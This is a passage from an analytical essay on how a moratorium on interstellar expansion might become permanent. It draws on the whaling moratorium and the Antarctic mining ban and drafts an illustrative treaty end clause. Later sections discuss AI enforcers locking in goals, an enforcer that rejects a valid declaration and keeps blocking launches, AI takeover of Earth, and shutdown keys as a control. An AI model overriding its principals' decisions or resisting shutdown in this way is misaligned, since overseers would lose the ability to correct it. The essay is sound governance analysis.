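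Forethought recognises part of this danger. Because excluded countries might steal the project's AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project, it recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. A guaranteed vote on ending the moratorium could be one of those assurances. Excluded countries would have to obtain that vote early, while they still had bargaining power. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the advanced chip supply chain, which would give them considerable influence in the first stages of an intelligence explosion.

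The note also recommends that the project's governance be explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. The parties could then choose a better deciding body once they understood the technology. But the interim board would have to negotiate away its own power, and if the talks failed it would probably remain in charge. The original agreement would therefore need to transfer the decision about the moratorium to another named body on a fixed date, and the AI enforcing the ban would need instructions to obey that body from then on.

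## How a temporary ban becomes permanent

A ban can outlast its purpose even when everyone agrees on who may end it. In 1982, for example, the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to review it by 1990, but it is still in force.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission's members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* committed them to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider" other catch limits, but did not specify what finding would allow whaling to resume. The limits therefore stay at zero until three-quarters of the members voting agree to change them.

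Many supporters of the whaling ban described it as temporary. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013) quotes the British delegation, which said in 1981 that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain's delegate, who called the ban a temporary interruption in 1982. Morishita is a Japanese fisheries scientist who argues for whaling, but he takes the quotations from the commission's meetings.

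The commission's scientists then spent about eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches that allows for uncertain data, false catch records and environmental disasters. One member of the scientific committee said that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if held to the same standard. The committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the commission did not adopt it in 1993. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, then resigned, writing that the commission's reasons had "nothing to do with science".

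The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in 1994. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) reported that the moratorium might end in less than a year. But the commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) required further steps to complete the wider scheme. Five years later, the International Whaling Commission (1999) still listed an inspection and observer system as unfinished.

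Inspection was a reasonable requirement, since a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if crews ignore it. But delegates met more than 40 times over more than a decade without completing the scheme, and the talks broke down in 2005. According to Morishita, opponents of whaling proposed a new condition whenever the other side accepted one. The opponents blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers on their ships and refusing to pay for enforcement.

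A compromise proposed in 2010 also failed. It would have kept the moratorium in the rules but let the International Whaling Commission (IWC) tolerate some whaling for ten years in return for much smaller catches. Campaigners feared that this would end the ban in practice, and a state planning agency, the California Coastal Commission, also opposed it (*Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal*, 2010). In September 2018, Japan proposed new catch limits for abundant stocks and an easier voting rule for later changes. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the IWC in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month.

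The moratorium also survived the commission's most recent meeting, which ended in Hobart, Australia, on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had submitted a resolution that offered a way to resume commercial whaling. According to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026) notes that similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024 were also withdrawn.

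### Why the ban lasted

The temporary ban on commercial whaling has lasted partly because many members of the International Whaling Commission stopped trying to manage whaling and began trying to abolish it. In 1981, Britain accepted that other countries had a legitimate commercial interest in whaling. In *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, Defra's statement on the Hobart meeting, a British minister calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" and wants it ended everywhere.

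The change was less complete than Morishita suggests. Britain said in 1979 that whaling should resume only if both whale stocks and killing methods improved, so animal suffering was an issue from the start. Morishita himself says that in 1982 some countries wanted a permanent ban. A party can vote for a temporary ban because it hopes the ban will never end, and the others may not find out until the review.

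The voting rule helped those who wanted to keep the ban. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so if all 89 members vote, 23 can block a change. Before 1982 the same rule protected the whalers, because just over a quarter of the votes could block a moratorium. It now hinders both sides. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell four votes short of three-quarters in 2026.

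But Japan's 2018 proposal would have failed even under a simple-majority rule, because most members voted against it. The supermajority rule probably mattered more in 2006, when members declared, by a majority of one, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and some of its supporters might have balked at real catch limits, but under a simple-majority rule they could have ended the ban that year.

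The ban also lasted because the scientists could meet only the scientific part of the condition for ending it. The members had promised to consider new limits, not to adopt them, so they could accept every calculation and still vote no. In Morishita's account, the committee kept calculating catch limits even though it knew the commission would reject them. The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence could likewise continue after its scientific condition had been met.

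Other institutions came to rely on the whaling moratorium. In 2000, Japan asked the parties to the main treaty on trade in endangered species to relax its listing of Antarctic minke whales. The treaty's secretariat had provisionally found that the whales did not meet the biological criteria for the strictest category, but it recommended refusing the request because the moratorium was still in force. A moratorium on cosmic expansion could become entrenched in the same way if banks, insurers and the parties to other treaties all assumed that no expansion would happen.

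The countries most opposed to the whaling ban could escape it, which reduced the pressure to end it. Norway objected formally and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban. Japan left too, which removed a vote for lifting the ban. The industry that would benefit from lifting it has also shrunk. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reports that Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak. Iceland resumed hunting in June 2026, but its government plans a bill in spring 2027 that could end whaling there permanently.

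Many people regard the moratorium's survival as a success. In many areas with good data, humpback whales have been increasing by about 10 per cent a year, fast enough to double a population in roughly seven years. Observers at Hobart praised the commission for holding firm, and the British minister said he was proud of his country's role in championing the ban. On this view, the members came to see after 1982 that people should not hunt whales at all, and the intentions of delegates 40 years earlier should not stop them from acting on that belief.

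This is a good argument for allowing a temporary ban to become permanent, but not for letting it happen by default. Members of the International Whaling Commission have never had the three-quarters majority needed to abolish whaling everywhere. With enough votes they could pass such a rule, as they did for the waters around Antarctica in 1994, when they banned commercial whaling there regardless of the state of the stocks. If humanity decides after long thought to stay in the solar system, it can likewise adopt a new rule making the ban permanent. The continuation of a moratorium isn't evidence that anyone has made that decision.

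### Growing used to a static world

Whaling was a small industry, and its end changed little for most people, but a long halt to larger changes might alter what people want. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) makes this objection to the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

He begins with ordinary social change, in which many small decisions are correlated and can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, so it would require what could fairly be called a world government. People living under it would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to consider that world ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and it might last forever.

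Much of the first part of this argument doesn't apply to a moratorium on expansion, because a moratorium restricts only launches and claims. There is still a danger that people could get used to the ban and that a veto could keep it in place. After 300 years, nobody alive would remember a time when leaving was legal, and settlement might seem as strange as commercial whaling now seems to many Britons.

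Slow work on an end condition can make this worse. Suppose that, on the day the ban begins, 85 per cent of members would vote to end it as soon as its condition was met, and that this share falls by one percentage point a year. A three-quarters majority is then available for 10 years, and a simple majority for 35. The whaling commission took 12 years to accept its scientists' procedure. If the end condition also took 12 years to meet, it would be met two years too late for a three-quarters vote. Support for ending the ban could also rise as probes became cheaper, so the drafters cannot assume that delay always favours the ban.

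In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepts that the regime might last forever but considers that better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity or creating astronomical suffering. The comparison is fair only if the ban prevents those outcomes. A moratorium on interstellar launches would do little against an AI that took over Earth, although it might stop the AI's probes from leaving.

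The same reader points out that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, and that large political movements still try to slow or reverse change. This suggests that people could tolerate a long reflection. It also supports Hanson's fear, because people who are comfortable without change have little reason to vote for it.

Another reader argues that a long reflection could permit many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it forbade irreversible ones and stayed committed to seeking the truth. One reply is that people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they were willing to devote enough resources to it. Launching a fast probe is an unusually clear case of an irreversible step, which makes it easier to define what the moratorium forbids, but not to decide when to lift the ban.

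According to one reply, governments probably could not delay technologies that people want for themselves, such as treatments for ageing, but might be able to delay expensive ones with little personal benefit. Interstellar settlement is of the second kind. Few voters would gain from a galaxy that their descendants might reach in millions of years, so a ban would be relatively easy to keep and few voters would campaign to end it.

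Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson has written about a future economy run by emulated human brains, and one reader objects that such a future would contain little of what people value now. Hanson replies that it would contain much that he values, perhaps more than today's world does. Someone who shares his view would lose more from a permanent ban and have less to fear from lifting it too early.

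### What an AI enforcer adds

Norway, Iceland and Japan could go on whaling because nobody was prepared to stop them by force. Nobody could continue a banned activity this way under an AI enforcer, which might also avoid the usual ways institutions decay. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

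The argument that a temporary ban could become permanent starts with data storage. A computer can keep many copies of a text, compare them and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are 11 copies, and each has a one per cent chance every year of an error in a particular word. If the system restores the majority version each year, most copies will be wrong in the same year only about once every two billion years. With 21 copies, the average wait is about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so an institution would store them far apart.

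Goals also have to be interpreted, and constitutions change in practice because new judges read the old words differently. An AI system could avoid this by keeping a copy of its original self and consulting it on new cases. Human dictatorships often change course when the dictator dies, but an AI enforcer would not grow old, so it could keep the same goals through every change of government around it.

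States have also fallen to foreign enemies. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power would face no such threat, except perhaps from aliens. An enforcer able to stop every settlement probe might already be close to having that power. The ban would help it stay that powerful by preventing any independent human settlement from growing up around another star and challenging it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would become feasible, without predicting that it will happen, and they assume that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal. Their argument is simplest if a system's goals are separate from the rest of it, like a file that it consults. If the goals are mixed up with everything else the system has learned, further learning could change them. Comparing the system with its stored original might reveal such changes, but someone or something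 would have to judge the comparison.

The same stability could also keep the ban temporary. The whaling commission's members changed their aims and added conditions. An enforcer with fixed instructions would do neither, and could end the ban in its 400th year on the terms the founders set.

But a bad clause would be much harder to repair. If the system restores the original text whenever a copy differs, it will also undo authorised amendments unless its designers have built it to recognise them. The designers therefore have to leave people a way to correct the system, and anyone who steals or forges the authority to use it could end the ban early.

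The acceptable risk of an early end depends on how bad an early end would be. If it would make the future 10 per cent worse, as in the earlier illustration of a breach, reducing the chance of a permanent ban by one percentage point justifies adding up to 10 points to the risk of an early end. If one early launch could destroy everything, the same reduction justifies adding at most one point.

### Failures to watch for

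A temporary ban could become permanent if its enforcer reads the ending condition literally. Suppose the moratorium ends when the parties have allocated "all resources beyond the solar system", and they divide every known galaxy. An astronomer then finds a faint galaxy missing from the catalogue, and the enforcer rules that the allocation is incomplete. Since astronomers will keep finding faint objects, the ban never ends, even though every party considers the matter settled.

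An early sign that a temporary ban may become permanent is disagreement between the enforcer and the people who wrote the clause for ending it. They can test for this long before the clause's condition is met by giving the enforcer hypothetical cases every year and comparing its rulings with those of a human panel. A few odd rulings on far-fetched cases may be harmless. If the enforcer repeatedly rules that an allocation everybody accepts would not meet the condition, the parties should act while they still agree on what they meant.

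The remedy is to let the deciding body issue interpretations that bind the enforcer. But a majority could then use an interpretation to end the ban in practice, for example by ruling that a self-copying probe is a scientific instrument. If each ruling had a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly permitting launches, 20 rulings would add nearly 10 percentage points to the risk of an early end. If an early end would make the future 10 per cent worse, this added risk is worth accepting only if the rulings reduce the chance of a permanent ban by about one percentage point or more. Limiting the number of rulings would reduce the risk of an early end.

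A temporary ban could become permanent if nobody can show that the conditions for ending it have been met. This could happen with two conditions discussed earlier: that no undiscovered danger remains, and that humanity's values have stopped changing. An AI enforcer would not get impatient and settle for a reasonable guess, as a tired committee might, so the ban would stay in place.

The whale sanctuary around Antarctica is a mild example. In 2004, ten years after it began, outside experts reviewed it for the whaling commission. In a summary that Morishita reprints, they criticised its vague, hard-to-measure goals and its lack of an effective system for monitoring progress. The drafters could have noticed these problems at the start by asking what measurement would show that the sanctuary had worked.

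One early sign that a moratorium is becoming permanent is a series of reports of progress in which no figure gets closer to a stated target. Another is that two teams with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions and can't name an observation that would settle the disagreement. The parties can replace the condition for ending the moratorium with something measurable, such as a safety test with a fixed pass mark, but they then accept that a system may pass the test without being safe.

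That risk grows if builders can keep trying. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe design 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it will do so at least once in 10 independent attempts is 65 per cent. Builders will also learn what the test measures and design for that instead of for safety. Limiting repeat attempts and keeping part of the test secret would help, but both would make it easier for the testers to reject a safe design. Choosing a measurable condition therefore increases the risk of ending the moratorium early more than clarifying a badly worded one does.

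A temporary ban could become permanent if the body meant to end it no longer exists. An enforcer might wait for a declaration from an assembly that dissolved two centuries ago. Human officials would probably find a substitute, but an AI system built to obey only that assembly might reject every other body as an impostor, though it would be right about most of them.

An institution usually weakens before it disappears. Members stop paying dues, leave seats empty or send nobody to meetings. According to Greenpeace, Finland and Luxembourg supported the South Atlantic whale sanctuary but were absent when it failed by four votes at Hobart. Two absences don't amount to a collapse, but a moratorium's parties should worry if attendance falls so low that the assembly could no longer reach the majority needed to end the ban.

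The treaty can name successors, but the enforcer also needs to know when one takes over. For example, authority might pass after the assembly has failed to hold a valid meeting for 10 years. A state that expected the successor to permit launches could then boycott the assembly until the time ran out, or bribe others to do so. If such a plot had a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding each year, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 years.

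This is a serious drawback, but the rule of succession used earlier gives a body like the UN a more than 92 per cent chance of disappearing within 1,000 years. If its disappearance would make the ban permanent, a successor is worth having even if ending the ban early is as bad as never leaving. The case for a successor is weaker for a moratorium of a few decades, because the assembly will probably survive that long.

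The treaty could instead let the ban lapse if its deciding body disappears. That would prevent an endless wait, but it would also let anyone who destroyed the body launch immediately. Passing authority to a successor would at least leave someone who could refuse permission. The parties could also make the enforcer's mandate expire unless they renew it. Launches would then become possible as soon as a renewal failed, even if nobody had decided to end the moratorium.

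## Drafting an end clause and testing it

Drafters of an end clause have few models to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that contains a condition for ending the whole treaty. Most cover only how a single state may leave. The most elaborate model for a moratorium is Article 25 of the protocol that bans mining in Antarctica, which the survey did not include.

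### The Antarctic mining ban

The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) took effect on 14 January 1998. Its Article 7 prohibits all mineral resource activity except scientific research. The procedure for amending this ban changes in 2048, but many people mistakenly believe that the ban itself expires then. *The Antarctic Treaty*, from the environmental coalition ASOC, addresses this mistake. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that the parties reaffirmed the ban in 2023.

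Until then, an amendment needs the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the states that vote at Antarctic Treaty meetings. This prevents a majority from lifting the ban if they find valuable ore and come to care less about conservation. The same rule would work in space for a short first term, but over a longer one it would give every state a veto.

From January 2048, any Consultative Party may call a conference to review the protocol, and the others can't prevent it. The ban stays in force during the talks, so nobody has a reason to have mining equipment ready by that date. A similar review step would work well in a moratorium on cosmic expansion.

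The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, as long as that majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 (the founders), which means at least 20 of them. This stops newer parties from overturning what the founders agreed. But the change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 founders. If each founder independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, there would be a 26 per cent chance that all of them would ratify.

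The founders' special role would fail in a long moratorium, because a state that has vanished can't ratify anything. If each of 26 founding states has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of disappearing without a successor, the chance that all 26 still exist after a century is about 7 per cent.

Article 25 of the protocol also keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether and on what conditions mining is acceptable. Any proposal to lift the ban has to contain such a regime, which prevents a gap between the ban and the new rules. A moratorium on expansion needs this protection even more, because even a one-day gap could start a race to expand.

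The last step lets any party leave the protocol if a change to the mining ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. According to Daily Maverick (2025), American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause to protect future rights to exploit resources. The clause puts pressure on a state that refuses to ratify, because its refusal may lead to mining without any agreed rules. A state that wants to leave must still wait until at least 2053, and 20 of the founders must first vote for a change.

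The withdrawal provision would fail worst in space. Other states could see an Antarctic mine under construction, put pressure on its owner and perhaps get it closed. But a state that left the moratorium could launch the day its withdrawal took effect, and nobody could recall a fast probe. The wording also lets "any party" withdraw, including one whose own refusal to ratify blocked the amendment. A state with good launchers could exploit this by voting for a change, declining to ratify it, and leaving five years later.

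Even without the withdrawal clause, states might still be able to leave the treaty. Finke quotes the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal from such a treaty if the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters should therefore forbid withdrawal expressly and list the changes they foresee, such as cheaper probes or a state outside the treaty preparing to launch. Some states might then refuse to sign. Finke also warns that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty.

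### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference. It keeps Article 25's delayed review and requirement for rules, but drops the founders' veto and forbids withdrawal.

1. **First term.** The moratorium starts when this treaty takes effect. Nobody may end it in the first 30 years.
2. **End conditions.** After the first term, the moratorium ends one year after the Assembly declares either (a) that it has adopted an allocation, or (b) that the deliberation described in Annex A is complete and that it has adopted the resulting rule on settlement, which may be a permanent ban.
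3. **Launch rules.** Neither declaration is valid unless binding rules for launches, or a rule forbidding them, will be in force when the moratorium ends.
4. **Deciding body.** The Assembly of all parties decides by a two-thirds majority of states that together represent more than half of the parties' population. If it holds no valid meeting for 10 years, its powers pass to a Council of 15 people, drawn by lot from a list to which every party contributes.
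5. **Default allocation.** If the Assembly has made no declaration by the end of year 90, the moratorium ends under the allocation and launch rules in Annex B. Each party receives 60 per cent of the share that matches its population on the day of signing. A trustee keeps the other 40 per cent closed to settlement, for people not yet born.
6. **Enforcer.** The enforcer's mandate lapses when the moratorium ends.
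7. **Withdrawal.** No party may withdraw.

The default allocation is deliberately unattractive. A party with a fifth of the population would get 12 per cent of the resources under the default, but could get 20 per cent in a deal that distributed everything. Opponents of expansion would also dislike the default, because it permits launches. Both groups therefore have a reason to negotiate before year 90. The drawback is that the parties can agree to give themselves the resources that the default would hold for future people.

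The parties also have to agree on Annex B before they sign. For an agreement on AI, Finke prefers to postpone such decisions. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend it by two years or let it end. A short agreement like this would be easier to sign, but a moratorium that ended without agreed conditions would permit the race it had delayed. The parties could instead sign a rough first version of Annex B and improve it during the first term.

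### When everyone agrees early

Suppose all the parties agree on an allocation in year 6. Under the clause, they must still wait another 24 years. At Ord's rate, this delay loses only about 5 parts in a billion to receding galaxies. The risk of a breach matters more. If each year carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach that makes the future 10 per cent worse, waiting 24 years loses about 0.24 per cent of the future's expected value.

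The agreement might also collapse during the wait. In 1988, states finalised an agreement that would have permitted regulated mining in Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, Australia and then France decided against bringing it into force and pushed for the present protocol instead. The parties agreed to that protocol, which bans mining, in 1991.

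Supporters of the ban will see this as a case for delay, since the interval let governments correct a mistake. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that nearly every past society has made serious moral errors, and that settlers could spread ours irreversibly across the universe. If the 24-year wait had a 5 per cent chance of revealing an error that made the allocation 10 per cent worse, its expected benefit would be 0.5 per cent of the future's value, about twice what it loses.

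But the clause can't reliably impose the wait. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, so they could repeal paragraph 1 early. The enforcer would then have to obey either the parties or the original text. If it obeys the text, early agreement can't lead to an early launch, but the parties also lose their best means of repairing a bad clause. It seems safer to let the enforcer accept a unanimous repeal after a pause of, say, five years, although one generation of governments could then cancel the protection that the first term gives to later ones.

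### When one power holds out

Suppose that one power has 18 per cent of the population but half of the industry around the Sun. In year 35 the others offer it 18 per cent of the galaxies, and it demands 40 per cent. A founder could block the deal under Article 25 by refusing to ratify, but the Assembly can outvote it under the illustrative clause. If the power persuades more than a third of the states to join it, they can block a deal until year 90, when its share under the default allocation will be 10.8 per cent.

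Refusing 18 per cent to get 10.8 makes sense only if the power expects to take more than its share. The clause gives it the opportunity, because the enforcer's mandate lapses on the day the ban ends, just when the allocation most needs protection. If the power could win 60 per cent in a race, it would do better to wait and then ignore everyone else's title. The launch rules would still forbid this, but nobody could enforce them.

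The drafters could fix this by transferring the enforcer's powers to a smaller launch authority, which would let a probe leave only if it carried a nightwatchman. Forethought notes that the space supplement to *AI 2040* briefly mentions such a rule as a way to enforce property rights.

The drawback is that an institution able to stop every launch would outlive the moratorium. If nobody could build a trustworthy nightwatchman, the launch rules would also turn the default allocation into a permanent ban. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a permanent ban, and that in all other cases the launch authority prevents a race that would be certain without it. The repair is then worthwhile only if the race would destroy more than 10 per cent of the future's value. Permitting some kinds of settlement that don't need a nightwatchman would reduce this drawback.

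A state that never signed the treaty poses a different problem. Finke recommends letting states leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, mainly because a state outside it might catch up with its members, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no such state existed. In a moratorium on expansion, such a clause would make things worse, because one outsider's threat to launch could free every member to launch too. The enforcer would instead have to stop the outsider's probes, at the risk of war with a state that had never accepted its authority. The parties could reduce that risk by guaranteeing outsiders a share under the default allocation, but this would weaken the incentive to sign.

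### When deliberation never converges

In year 90 the deliberation may still be going on. Perhaps 55 per cent of people favour one plan for the galaxies, the majority changes every few decades, and neither side can get two-thirds support for an allocation. The default allocation then takes effect and launches begin, so the clause avoids a permanent ban by cutting the deliberation short.

In the earlier worked example of a hidden moral error, deliberating for up to 1,100 years makes the future worth about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.79 for a deadline after one century, which is close to the clause's 90 years. The early deadline is therefore better only if longer deliberation has more than about a 13 per cent chance of leaving the ban in place for ever.

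The 40 per cent that the trustee holds limits the damage, because later generations could apply what they learned to those galaxies. The clause could also let the Assembly postpone the default allocation by a century at a time, up to four times. A deadline of 500 years, roughly the new maximum, raises the value in the example to 0.88, and the limit on postponements still guarantees that the moratorium ends.

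But this repair gives any coalition with two-thirds of the votes the power to keep everyone at home until year 490. It also weakens the pressure to compromise, because opponents of expansion no longer face a certain launch date. And after 400 years of postponements, a society may regard the limit as an outdated technicality. Removing it would require a unanimous vote, but this offers less protection than it seems to if hardly anyone wants to leave by then.

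### When the enforcer disputes the declaration

Suppose that in year 40, 130 of 190 parties vote to declare that an allocation is in place. The enforcer concludes that five governments took bribes, which leaves 125 valid votes, two short of the 127 required, so it keeps stopping probes. Paragraph 6 ends the enforcer's mandate when the moratorium ends, but the enforcer believes the moratorium hasn't ended, so the paragraph has no effect in the one case where it matters.

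The clause needs a judge, and the Antarctic protocol has a useful model. In a dispute between two states, each appoints one arbitrator and together they choose a third. If one side stalls, the President of the International Court of Justice makes the missing appointment. The tribunal can continue if a party fails to appear, and its members may not abstain. In an emergency, each step in the appointments must be finished within 14 days, and the tribunal must decide on temporary measures within two months of its chair's appointment. A moratorium could use the same timetable to hear the enforcer's evidence during the year between the declaration and the first launch.

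The tribunal adds another institution that somebody could bribe, and its ruling is useless if the enforcer ignores it. A stronger fix would make the enforcer depend on permission it can't produce itself. For example, five key-holders on different worlds could each issue a digital key every year, and the enforcer would shut down unless it received enough keys. The key-holders would have to stop issuing keys once the tribunal had upheld the declaration.

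The number of keys required determines which error is more likely. For illustration, the table uses a 1 per cent chance each year that a key-holder accidentally fails to issue a key, independently of the others.

| Keys the enforcer needs each year | Holders who could end the ban early by refusing | Holders who could prolong the ban by continuing | Chance of an accidental shutdown within 90 years |
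|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 99 per cent |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 per cent |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.09 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | less than 0.001 per cent |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | less than 0.001 per cent |

Requiring three keys seems a reasonable compromise, although three corrupt key-holders could then cause either error. The arrangement also assumes engineers can build a superintelligence that shuts down when the keys stop. If nobody can guarantee this, the parties can't rely on the tribunal or the keys, and they should not build the enforcer.

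An override also has a drawback when the enforcer is right. If the five governments did take bribes and the tribunal missed it, the enforcer must let launches begin based on a fraudulent vote.

### When the parties no longer exist

States can disappear soon after signing a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The treaty survived because Russia and three other former Soviet republics took on its obligations under a new protocol in 1992. They could do so because everyone knew which governments had inherited the missiles. If the peoples of Earth merged into a federation, or moved to settlements with no connection to the old states, it might be much harder to tell who had inherited a galaxy.

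The clause names a successor to the Assembly, but both bodies could be gone when the parties need them. The rule of succession used earlier gives an institution as old as the UN a 47 per cent chance of lasting another 90 years. If the Council were equally durable and its survival didn't depend on the Assembly's, there would be a 28 per cent chance that neither existed in year 90. The Council would probably be less durable, because its list of members comes from the parties and would shrink to nothing as they disappeared. The Antarctic protocol has the same weakness. If the President of the International Court of Justice can't appoint an arbitrator, the task passes to the Vice-President and then to the next most senior judge, which helps only while the court exists.

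The default date works without any of these bodies, because the moratorium ends in year 90 even if nobody meets to declare it. But Annex B allocates the galaxies to states that may no longer exist by then, under a trustee that may also be gone. If the moratorium ends when nobody can say who owns what, the strongest group will probably take everything.

The default allocation could go to living people instead of states, so that it would still have recipients even if other governments had replaced the signatories. Somebody would have to keep a register of those people, and the parties would need to decide before signing whether digital minds could join it. If they excluded digital minds, the register might leave out most of the population by year 90. If they included them, they would have to cap the total share that each family of copies could receive, and they would be fixing the rights of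 digital minds before anyone had met them.
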